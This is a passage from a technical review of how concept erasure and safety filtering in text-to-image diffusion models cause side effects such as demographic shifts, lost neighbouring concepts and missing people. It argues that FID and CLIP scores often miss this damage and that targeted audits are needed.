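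If CLIP scores for individual images typically vary by 3 points, the sampling error of the average is about 0.017 points, 14 times the size of the fall. Indoor basketball courts would have to appear in about 240 of the captions to lower the average by 0.1 points. FID would probably respond even less, because when the share of damaged images is small, FID changes roughly with the square of that share.

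## Fewer women, different faces: filtered training data and concept erasure

When OpenAI prepared its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it removed violent and sexual images from the training data so that the model would not learn to produce them. OpenAI was surprised to find that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women. Researchers have since looked for similar shifts after concept erasure, but the results are less clear.

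### How OpenAI found the shift

OpenAI trained classifiers as filters and set them to catch nearly all the unwanted images, even if this meant losing many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5 percent of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

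OpenAI then looked for the same shift in the training captions. It counted words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent.

These counts confirm the direction of the shift but don't explain its size. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50 to 47.8 percent, yet the model draws almost no female CEOs. The filters may have removed more images of women from some categories than from others, or the model may amplify small imbalances in its data. OpenAI didn't publish image counts for "a ceo" or any other prompt, so the size of the shift in the generated images is unknown.

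OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more women than men. It also suspected that the classifiers were biased. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) notes that detectors of sexual content tend to flag more images of women than of men.

An experiment at Google helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) generated 40,904 images with a model trained on filtered data. They then calculated what a filter would block if it rejected the 5 percent of images that scored highest for sexual content.

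| Prompts | Images of women blocked | Images of men blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gender not specified | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Gender specified | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Gender specified, otherwise identical prompts | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The filter blocked more images of women than of men only when the prompt didn't specify gender. When prompts differed only in gender, such as "a female doctor sits in an office" and the same sentence with "male", it blocked more images of men. This is consistent with context mattering more than a general tendency to flag women, although OpenAI's classifiers may have behaved differently.

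Hao and colleagues also found that sexual prompts mostly produced women and violent prompts mostly produced men. Filtering out violent content might therefore partly offset the effect of filtering out sexual content. OpenAI used both filters and reported only their combined effect on the captions. The Google experiment didn't compare its model with an unfiltered one, so it can't show whether filtering changed the balance of men and women in the model's images.

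### Repairing the balance

OpenAI's fix gives more weight in training to the kinds of images the filters removed most often. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and the filters remove 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. The remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs, so doubling the weight of each dog photograph restores the balance.

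The method finds such weights without anyone having to decide which features matter:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from.
3. Give each image $x$ in the filtered dataset the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

4. Multiply the image's training loss by this weight.

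In the example, the classifier would give a dog a 60 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, so the dog's weight would be $0.6/0.4=1.5$. A cat would have about a 43 percent chance and a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, as required.

The classifier must not be too accurate, because if it learned the filters' exact rule, every remaining image would get the same weight and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier based on the features of a small CLIP model, which could distinguish broad categories but not the precise boundary between kept and removed images.

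After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, its output was much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased examples. In the weighted captions, the reductions for "woman" and "man" became 1 percent and −1 percent. OpenAI's wording reverses the order of the words, but the earlier figures suggest that "woman" was 1 percent less frequent and "man" 1 percent more frequent.

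The caption counts measure the training data, and OpenAI gave no figures for the repaired model's images. OpenAI also intended the repair only to restore the original balance, in which the prompt "a ceo" already produced more men than women.

This case shows that looking at images generated from a revealing prompt and counting words in captions can expose a demographic shift. OpenAI published no FID or CLIP comparison of the two GLIDE models, so we can't tell whether those scores would have missed the shift. As in the two-cluster calculation, the change in FID would depend on how many test prompts asked for people of unspecified gender.

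### What later system cards report

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the model's risks and safety tests, reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The card says this reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures.

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who appeared White, female and young. In response, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people. To test this fix, OpenAI examined the rewritten prompts but didn't count the people in the resulting images.

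OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) does include such counts. It compares DALL·E 3 with a newer generator, 4o image generation, on prompts that don't specify gender or race. OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt and recorded how often the set included more than one gender. It also calculated the entropy of the gender distribution, which is 0 if all the people have the same gender and 1 if men and women are equally common.

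| Prompts | Model | Women | Prompts producing more than one gender | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL·E 3 | 14% | 35% | 0.17 |
| Individuals | 4o | 21% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Groups | DALL·E 3 | 35% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Groups | 4o | 44% | 100% | 0.95 |

The overall share of women hides differences between prompts. If every prompt for an individual had produced 14 percent women, DALL·E 3's entropy would be:

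$$-0.14\log_2 0.14-0.86\log_2 0.86\approx0.58$$

The reported figure is only 0.17, apparently because OpenAI averaged it over prompts and about two-thirds of the prompts produced the same gender in all 20 images. An edit could make one mixed prompt all-male and another all-female without changing the overall gender split.

The 14 percent figure also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women. That finding came partly from requests by early users, while the 2025 test used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". OpenAI had also introduced prompt rewriting in the meantime. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports 83 percent women for DALL-E in one comparison. Such figures depend heavily on the prompts, so measuring an edit's effect requires running the same prompts before and after it. None of these system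 cards provides that comparison for a training-data filter.

The two 2026 cards report no demographic tests. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers unsafe output, biological risks and ways to identify generated images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company still uses safety classifiers to filter training data and includes significance tests for changes in unsafe output. OpenAI may run demographic tests internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the filtering changed who appears in the images.

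### EMMA's bias score

Concept erasure could cause a demographic shift even when the target has nothing to do with gender, because the edit changes weights that the model also uses to draw people. EMMA, the benchmark that found large losses of artistic styles, tests for this. Wei and colleagues generated images from a neutral prompt, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and from versions that replace "person" with "man" or "woman". Their gender score is:

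$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x_i^{\text{neutral}},x_i^{\text{man}})-f(x_i^{\text{neutral}},x_i^{\text{woman}})\Big]$$

The function $f$ measures how similar two images are. A positive score means the neutral images look more like the images of men. For ethnicity, the team compared neutral images with images of White people and of Black or Asian people, and a positive score means the neutral images look more like those of White people.

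EMMA measures similarity with both CLIP's image features and structural similarity. The CLIP results are in the main paper and the structural ones are in the supplement. The table compares the scores of unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the range of scores after ESD, across EMMA's five domains.

| Score | Similarity measure | Base model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | CLIP | 0.005 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
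| Black people | CLIP | 0.031 | 0.024 to 0.028 |
| Asian people | CLIP | 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| Gender | Structural | 0.051 | 0.046 to 0.052 |
| Black people | Structural | 0.051 | 0.035 to 0.039 |
| Asian people | Structural | 0.026 | 0.005 to 0.020 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that ESD consistently amplifies gender and ethnic bias. Their tables contradict the claim about ethnicity, since none of ESD's 20 ethnicity scores is higher than the base model's. The CLIP gender score did rise in all five domains, but the structural score fell in four and rose by 0.001 in the fifth.

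### Whether the gender increase is real

The paper gives no error bars. The gender test uses 15 sets of prompts with ten images per prompt, so the base model's score is an average of about 150 comparisons. If the difference in similarity had a standard deviation of 0.05 across comparisons, the base score would have a standard error of about 0.004. ESD's scores average 0.011, only 0.006 higher than the base score. Images from the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, which would make the true error larger.

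A rise in all five domains is less convincing than it looks, because every domain uses the same base score of 0.005. If that score happened to be too low, all the edits would appear to increase bias. This may have happened, since 15 of the 20 edited scores across the four methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 are higher than the base score, and their average is about 0.008. ESD is still above that average in four domains, so the result justifies a larger test.

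Even a precise score would not reveal how many men and women appear. Suppose that each neutral image shows either a man or a woman, and that two images of the same gender are more similar by an amount $g$ than two images of different genders. If $m$ is the share of men in the neutral images, the expected score is:

$$B=g\,(2m-1)$$

A rise from 0.005 to 0.011 means that the share of men grew from 55 to 61 percent if $g=0.05$, but from 62.5 to 77.5 percent if $g=0.02$. Wei and colleagues don't report $g$, though they could estimate it from the images of men and women they had already generated.

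An edit can also change $g$ without changing who appears. If an edited model draws nearly the same picture for "a man" and "a woman", $g$ and the bias score are both close to zero, even if everyone in the pictures is male. This may explain part of the apparent success of FMN, the only method that Wei and colleagues found to reduce bias consistently. FMN lowered the structural scores for ethnicity from over 0.10 to about 0.01 or less, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to draw other concepts, so its images may have become less responsive to the prompt.

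The choice of similarity measure also affects the results. CLIP and structural similarity respond to poses, clothing and backgrounds as well as the person. The team tried a third measure, DreamSim, but dropped it because it often disagreed with their judgement of which images looked alike. Their example images suggest a real shift in some cases. After ESD erased "cat", images of "two people" riding an elephant looked more like the images of men than the images of women. However, these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

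The gender results don't support Wei and colleagues' suggestion that longer fine-tuning causes larger shifts in bias. FMN used 35 training steps and ESD used 200, but FMN's average change in the CLIP gender score was larger (0.009 against 0.006), although in the opposite direction.

EMMA also includes Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered sexual content from its training data. The CLIP scores show more bias in version 2.1 than in version 1.4 for gender (0.009) and for both ethnic comparisons (0.052 and 0.067). The structural scores also show more bias for ethnicity, but not for gender. The two versions also differ in their text encoders and other training choices, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

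FID improved after ESD in all five of EMMA's domains. For harmful content, it fell from 76.95 to 69.66. Wei and colleagues computed FID on the prompts for erasure and retention, not on the images of people used for the bias test, so the improvement doesn't show that FID missed a demographic shift. They report no average CLIP score for either set.

### Nudity erasure and gender

Edits that remove nudity have a clearer link to gender. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which introduced the method RECE, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated one image for each of 4,703 risky prompts and used NudeNet, an automatic detector, to count exposed female and male body parts. NudeNet found 204 female and 56 male parts in images from the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns below show scores on 30,000 COCO captions, with the base model's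 images as the reference set for FID.

| Method | Fall in female parts | Fall in male parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 31.33 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 97% | 66% | 31.16 | 7.87 |
| RECE | 96% | 82% | 30.95 | 2.82 |
| ESD | 93% | 77% | 30.45 | 3.73 |
| UCE | 82% | 52% | 31.26 | 1.82 |
| SLD | 62% | 34% | 30.95 | 2.60 |
| Selective Amnesia | 76% | 93% | 30.57 | 17.34 |

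Every method except Selective Amnesia removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Newer counts in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) show the same pattern for ESD, where counts fell by 92 percent for female body parts and 73 percent for male body parts.

Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model's association of "nudity" mostly with women. They generated 60 images from that word alone, and NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male part. An edit that targets "nudity" therefore targets mostly images of women. This doesn't explain why Selective Amnesia had the opposite result.

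The male counts should be interpreted carefully because 46 of the base model's 56 male parts were bare chests, which many developers would not want to remove. *VisualErase* (2026) also warns that male torsos, and even fully covered people, can trigger NudeNet. Counting only genitalia leaves very small numbers, but most methods still reduce female cases more than male ones. The base model produced 21 female and 10 male cases, compared with 1 female and 10 male after Concept Ablation, and 6 female and 8 male after UCE.

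This asymmetry is mainly a failure to remove the target, so scores meant to measure preservation can't be expected to detect it, and here they don't. UCE and Concept Ablation have the largest gaps between women and men but also the highest CLIP scores of the edited models.

The counts also don't show what replaced the nude women. An edited model might draw the same woman with clothes on, draw a man instead, or draw nobody. A developer would want only the first outcome, but all three reduce the number of exposed female body parts.

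### When people disappear altogether

Some edits appear to remove the person along with the nudity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, show examples in which AdvUnlearn, STEREO and a third method, AGE, fail to draw anyone for the harmless prompt "A person". Human annotators counted the people in the images and found that existing methods often left them out. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with SalUn and attributes it to the method's training on unsafe images, which leads the model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

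Kim and colleagues propose an automatic measure of this damage, the CARE score. The edited model generates images from prompts that mention a person, and CLIP compares each image with the word "person" and 80 unrelated labels. The score is the share of images that match "person" best. Across several targets and methods, its correlation with the human counts was 0.905. The main exception was STEREO, which scored low because its figures were present but barely recognisable.

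They argue that FID and the CLIP score fail to measure such losses because neither checks for a specific concept. But COCO captions mention people often, so a model that stops drawing people should have a somewhat lower CLIP score. AdvUnlearn's CLIP score on COCO fell noticeably in its developers' test. An evaluator could have inferred from that drop that something was wrong, but not that people were missing.

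The CARE score would not reveal a change from women to men, since both count as a "person". None of these studies counted the men and women a model drew for ordinary prompts before and after removing nudity. Such a count is feasible. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) generated 200 images per prompt from unedited models, discarded those with no person, no clearly identifiable gender, or both men and women, and dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images.

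An evaluator using this procedure on an edited model would also have to report how many images contained no person, because simply discarding them would hide the kind of damage Kim and colleagues found. For a single prompt, the evaluator would need about 90 usable images from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 50 to 30 percent, and about 1,600 from each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 45 percent.

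## Steering instead of erasing: missed damage and a possible false alarm

Most of the damage described so far followed edits to a model's weights or training data. Steering during generation leaves the original model intact, and a developer can switch it off. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents this as an advantage of its method and warns that changing the weights can lower the quality of unrelated content. But steering still changes how each image is computed, so it can also affect harmless images if the method isn't precise enough.

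### Guiding the denoiser away from unsafe content

SLD, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced, adds a term $\gamma$ to the guidance formula. The denoiser makes a third prediction at each step, for a text $S$ that lists unwanted content such as violence, nudity and weapons:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\big]$$

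$$\gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for $S$ by at least a threshold $\lambda$, so the push away from $S$ acts only on the remaining elements. A momentum term strengthens the push where its direction stays the same.

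SLD has four presets. Weak sets $\lambda$ to 0 and waits 15 steps before intervening, which preserves the image's overall layout. Max starts immediately and sets $\lambda$ to 1, the top of its range, so it acts almost everywhere in the image, even when the prompt is harmless. For prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, Medium tended to add something like a bikini, while Strong and Max added more clothing.

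On 30,000 COCO images, FID rose from 14.43 for the base model to 18.76 with Max. The CLIP distance, for which lower is better, rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. Schramowski and colleagues also asked people to compare images generated from a different set of prompts. For Max, 63.6 percent judged the SLD image equal or better in quality, which they interpret as a slight preference for SLD. But this figure includes ties, so it would be 63.5 percent with no preference either way if 27 percent of the answers were ties and the rest split evenly.

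The user study therefore suggests that people had no strong preference, even though FID rose by four points. But it doesn't show that the rise was entirely a false alarm. When Yoon and colleagues tested Max on COCO, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 28.5, and TIFA, a score based on questions about the image, fell from 0.803 to 0.720.

### Changing the prompt's embedding

SAFREE works on the prompt before and during generation:

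1. Convert a list of unsafe terms into embeddings. All combinations of these embeddings form the unsafe subspace.
2. Leave out each word of the prompt in turn and measure how far the average of the remaining embeddings lies from that subspace. A larger distance means that the missing word was pulling the prompt towards unsafe content. Flag the word if the distance is more than 1 percent above the average for the other words.
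3. Remove the unsafe component from each flagged word's embedding, then project the result back into the space that the prompt's own embeddings span.
4. Use the altered prompt for some of the denoising steps, with more steps if the projection changed the prompt more.
5. Weaken some coarse features of the half-finished image that the altered prompt has strengthened.

The second step compares each word with the others in the same prompt, so it can flag words in a harmless prompt too. The fourth step limits the resulting changes but doesn't prevent them. With the published settings, its formula always gives between five and nine steps.

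Yoon and colleagues found some side effects in their own tests of SAFREE. After they used it to remove Van Gogh's style, the language model GPT-4o identified Van Gogh in 35 percent of the images meant to show that style, down from 95 percent. The identification rate for other artists also fell, from 95 to 85 percent. UCE preserved the other artists' styles, with a rate of 98 percent, but did not remove Van Gogh's at all.

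### Switching off features inside the model

The method that Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, propose acts on the denoiser's internal activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. To find the features that belong to a concept $c$, SAeUron compares each feature's average activation $\mu_i$ on images of $c$ with its average on all other images:

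$$\mathrm{score}(i,c)=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}$$

During generation, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active, then converts the result back into an ordinary activation. The other features stay the same, so Cywiński and Deja expect little effect on other concepts.

However, because the score averages over all other concepts, it can easily hide the fact that the target shares a feature with one neighbour. Suppose there are 20 equally common concepts, and a feature supplies 10 percent of the total activation for dogs, 10 percent for wolves and none for the other 18. Its score for "dog" is $0.10-0.10/19\approx0.095$. A feature found only in dogs would score 0.10, so SAeUron would treat the two features almost alike, although switching off the shared one would also affect wolves.

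Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found this kind of interference in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. When they used SAeUron to remove dogs in a cartoon style, its images of flowers in a cartoon style also got worse. They attribute this to the autoencoder's training, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and so encourages related concepts to share features. Their alternative, SAEParate, adds a training term that separates the activation patterns of different concepts, even when they share a style or an object. They report that it helps most when the concept being removed closely resembles those that should be kept.

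### Whether leaving the weights alone prevents damage

The study of 13 methods by Wang and colleagues allows a direct comparison between steering and changing the weights. Besides SLD, SAFREE and SAeUron, it includes SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation. The table pairs each of these four with a weight-changing method that removes its targets about equally well.

| Method | Changes weights | Target no longer recognised | Neighbours kept | Controls kept |
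|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | no | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| CPE | yes | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| SAFREE | no | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| TRUST | yes | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| SEOT | no | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| UCE | yes | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SAeUron | no | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| EraseDiff | yes | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |

In every pair, the method that changes the weights kept more of both the neighbours and the controls. Other pairings would favour steering, since RECE and STEREO kept fewer neighbours than SLD. On average, the two approaches kept almost the same share of neighbours, 66.9 percent for the four steering methods and 66.1 percent for the other nine.

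Wang and colleagues conclude that the breadth of an intervention matters more than whether it changes the weights. SLD, which disturbs the model's activations broadly, lost many neighbours, but the target appeared in only 0.5 percent of images when a prompt suggested it without naming it. SEOT acts more narrowly and kept most neighbours, but the target still appeared in 24.5 percent of such images.

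SAeUron fits this account less well. It is meant to be narrow, and the target reappeared in 27.6 percent of images for indirect prompts, yet its average retention was low. Retention varied widely by target. SAeUron kept 85.6 percent of the neighbours of "cat", 82.5 percent for "horse", 63.5 percent for "bear" and 4.3 percent for "dog". (The team couldn't test "castle", because the published autoencoder has no feature for it.) All the neighbours of "dog" are dogs, so the lowest figure partly reflects successful removal. But some of the damage was real, since SAeUron also kept only 73 percent of the controls when erasing "dog", compared with 94 to 96 percent for the other three animals.

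The settings probably make steering look worse than it would in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues ran SLD with its strongest preset. For SAFREE, they set the threshold so low that it flags any word whose distance exceeds half the average, which is probably nearly every word in a prompt. Their list of unwanted terms for SAFREE also contained sub-breeds, so it may have included some of the dogs later counted as lost neighbours. The results show that steering can do as much damage as changing the weights, but gentler settings might do less.

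Steering can also affect prompts unrelated to its target. When Komaei Koma and colleagues used SAFREE to remove nudity, the average score on harmless compositional prompts fell by 7.8 percent. Nine of the other 16 edits did better. The score for two-dimensional position fell by 31.3 percent, from 0.117 to 0.080, and the scores for texture and colour fell by 14.4 and 9.1 percent. The position score also fell by 31.2 percent with ACE, which changes the weights, so that drop isn't specific to steering.

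FID gave little sign of this damage, rising only from 17.87 to 18.19. UCE had a slightly worse FID, although its compositional average didn't fall. The CLIP score on harmless prompts close to the target was a better warning. It fell by 5.9 percent for SAFREE, more than twice as much as for UCE.

### Training with a reward for safe images

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, May 2026) reported the opposite pattern, a large rise in FID with an almost unchanged CLIP score. Its method steers the model with a reward during further training, which changes the weights only through small added adapters.

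The reward comes from HPSv2, a version of CLIP adapted to predict which images people prefer. The team first used HPSv2 to embed a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and a few explicit ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction $v$. With $z_T$ for the embedding of the prompt and $z_I$ for that of the generated image, both also of length 1, the reward is:

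$$r=\begin{cases} z_I\cdot\dfrac{z_T+0.5\,v}{\lVert z_T+0.5\,v\rVert} & \text{if } z_T\cdot v<0\\[2ex] z_I\cdot z_T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the prompt points towards the unsafe side, the reward compares the image with a safer version of the prompt. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce safe images for unsafe prompts. As in *FlowErase-RL*, training favours the higher-scoring images in each group. The main experiments use groups of 16.

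The training prompts included about 1,900 that asked for nudity and over 7,100 harmless ones about combinations of objects, colours, numbers and positions. After training, NudeNet detected 31 exposed body parts in images for the 4,703 risky prompts, down from 646.

### Whether the higher FID was a false alarm

On 3,000 COCO prompts, FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28, while the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. Four of the seven other methods in the comparison had much lower FIDs, between 37.41 for UCE and 40.73 for ESD.

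Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the increase to training on generated images, which differ from the COCO photographs in the reference set. They interpret FID as a sign that the distribution of images has shifted, not as a measure of visual quality. This describes FID reasonably well, but their explanation for the increase is incomplete, because ESD also learns from the base model's output instead of photographs, and its FID rose by only about three points.

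The team's comparison of different rewards also suggests that other factors matter. Every edited model in the table below learned from images it had generated itself. SafeCLIP here means a reward for matching harmless prompts combined with a penalty for matching unsafe ones. These scores come from a different test, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Reward | Harmless prompts | CLIP score | FID | Average unsafe score |
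|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| SafeCLIP with an extra penalty | 7,000 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 7,000 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |
| Penalty only | none | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |

FID rose by 1 to 12 points in every model except the penalty-only one. That range seems too wide for generated images to be the whole explanation. The choice of prompts and reward probably matters too. For example, HPSv2 favours images that people like, which may make the output less like COCO's ordinary snapshots.

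The main evidence that SafeDiffusion-R1 kept the model's abilities comes from GenEval, a compositional benchmark. Kumar and colleagues tested one version trained on both kinds of prompt and another trained only on the nudity prompts.

| GenEval task | Base model | Both kinds of prompt | Nudity prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Two objects | 39.7% | 61.4% | 43.9% |
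| Counting | 31.6% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Colour of one object | 74.7% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Position | 3.0% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Colours of two objects | 5.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Average | 42.1% | 47.8% | 44.1% |

The version trained on both kinds of prompt improved most, but its training included prompts similar to GenEval's, so its gain doesn't show that it would do better on other compositional prompts. The version trained only on nudity prompts is a fairer test. It produced 46 more correct images than the base model out of 2,212, which is about twice the standard error if we treat the images as independent. This is good evidence against a large loss of compositional ability and weak evidence of a gain.

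But the FID of 52.28 appears to come from the version trained on compositional tasks, and the paper gives no FID for the other. So the fairest compositional result and the worrying FID probably come from different models.

GenEval shows that the model with the high FID had not collapsed. It drew single objects almost perfectly and two objects together much more often than before. GenEval also detected a collapse in another version, which was trained with a wider range of safe and unsafe phrases and scored only 10.8 percent.

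But GenEval doesn't measure whether images look realistic or vary enough, and a change in either could have affected FID. A loss of variety is plausible because the reward is calculated for each image separately, so differences between images don't increase it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some rival methods achieve good FIDs by producing less varied images, but they don't measure variety for those methods or their own. Their example images look good, but they chose them themselves.

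The compositional results therefore support the narrower claim that a higher FID doesn't necessarily mean a less capable model, but they don't establish that the increase was harmless. A blind comparison of images generated from the same COCO prompts before and after training, and a measure of their variety, would test for harm more directly.

### Training and testing with related scorers

As with *FlowErase-RL*, the CLIP score adds little evidence here, because the reward for harmless prompts, HPSv2, is the same kind of similarity score. HPSv2 has different weights from the CLIP model used for testing, but it is itself a version of CLIP and probably misses many of the same problems. Training therefore counteracts damage that CLIP can detect on these prompts but does little to prevent other damage.

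The comparison of rewards fits this concern. Apart from the penalty-only model, the CLIP score rose and FID worsened in all five edited models. The images may have matched their prompts better, and FID may have worsened because of a harmless change in style. Or the models may have learned to raise the CLIP score while their images became worse in other ways. The two scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

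A fall in the CLIP score would have been more informative, since it would have happened despite the training. The score did fall, by almost four points, in the penalty-only model, which was rewarded for images that didn't match unsafe prompts but not for images that matched harmless ones. That model's FID also nearly doubled, and its images lost their structure.

GenEval is a partly independent check, because its object detector played no role in the reward. The gain on two objects is therefore more convincing than a similar gain in CLIP score would be, even though the model was trained on such prompts. Counting didn't improve, despite training prompts that specified numbers of objects. This fits CLIP's known weakness at counting, which would make the reward a poor training signal for that skill. GenEval's colour tasks are less independent, because they use CLIP to identify colours.

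## Targeted audits compared

A targeted audit measures one suspected kind of damage on prompts chosen to reveal it. The table compares the results of these audits in the cases so far with the FID and CLIP scores. A miss is "measured" if researchers computed the score and it changed little, improved, or failed to separate a damaging edit from a milder one. It is "inferred" if nobody published the score, so the conclusion rests only on how the score works.

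| Edit | Damage | What the scores showed | What revealed the damage | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity removed with AdvUnlearn | Compositional score down 37% | FID 17.9 to 18.5; CLIP score down 23% near the target | Compositional benchmark | FID: measured; CLIP: none |
| Nudity steered away with SAFREE | Compositional score down 8% | FID 17.9 to 18.2; CLIP score down 6% near the target | Compositional benchmark | FID: measured; CLIP: none |
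| Common objects erased | Adjectives move to surviving objects | Not reported | CLIP labels and questions about images | Inferred |
| One artist erased with ESD | Similar styles fall from 69% to 20% | FID 111 to 86, an improvement | Style classifier | FID: measured, on unusual prompts |
| 100 artists erased with ESD-x | Other artists' styles badly damaged | On COCO, FID up 1.2; CLIP score same as for a mild edit | CLIP score on prompts naming those artists | Both: measured |
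| "Cat" erased with UCE | Defects in related animals | Not computed | Defect model and human raters | Inferred |
| Pikachu erased with Receler | Bananas fall from 80% to 10% | FID 13.20 to 13.27 | Model that interprets images | FID: measured |
| Animals and castle erased with AdvUnlearn | 28% of neighbours lost | Not computed | CLIP labels | Inferred |
| "Gun" erased with Co-Erasing | Cameras fall from 93% to 40% | Each score close to that of an edit that kept most cameras | Test of three related objects | Both: measured |
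| "Football field" erased with SPARE | Basketball court harmed more than the target | No average over general prompts | CLIP similarity for each scene | Inferred |
| Sexual and violent training images filtered out | Almost no women for "a ceo" | Not published | Generated images and caption counts | Inferred |
| Nudity removed with SafeDiffusion-R1 | No compositional loss found | FID 37 to 52; CLIP score almost unchanged | Compositional benchmark | Possible false alarm by FID |

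The evidence against FID is stronger than the evidence against the CLIP score. Measurements show that FID missed damage in six rows, while the CLIP score missed it in only two. In two other rows, the CLIP score clearly indicated damage on prompts close to the target. In several rows, researchers also applied CLIP to one concept at a time, which helped reveal the damage.

The table can't show how often the scores miss damage, because it lists cases in which someone looked for damage. It also omits the collapses that FID did detect, such as EraseDiff's.

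### Building an audit

Most papers that propose an erasure method don't test concepts close to the target. Wei and colleagues reviewed nine of them and found that six tested random concepts and none tested similar ones. Their count is strict, since the MACE paper did test other artists after erasing 100. Of ten earlier benchmarks, three covered similar concepts and none measured gender or ethnic bias.

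The cases above suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down what the edit should remove and what should survive.
2. Choose neighbouring concepts and control concepts before looking at any results.
3. Write several prompts for each concept and run them through the base and edited models with the same random seeds.
4. Score each kind of damage separately, such as missing objects, wrong colours, visible defects and changes in who appears.
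5. Check the judge, whether a person or a program, on images from the edited model.
6. Report how well the edit removed its target, the average retention and the worst group.

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right output from an edited model depends on what was erased. If nudity was erased and a prompt asks for a naked person playing on a beach, the model should draw the person clothed on the same beach. If apples were erased and a prompt asks for an apple on a table, the model could draw the table empty or with something else on it. A developer who erases "dog" also has to decide whether to erase labradors.

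The choice of neighbours can change the result. When Wang and colleagues raised their cut-off for the distance between activations from the 10th to the 50th percentile, the number of neighbours rose from three to nine for "horse" and from one to nine for "castle". This hardly affected their estimate of overlap, but average retention would probably be higher with nine neighbours than with the closest three. Wei and colleagues instead ask ChatGPT for the five most similar concepts.

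Benitez Pereira and colleagues object to choosing neighbours by assumed similarity. An evaluator can address this objection by adding randomly chosen concepts from the same broad category.

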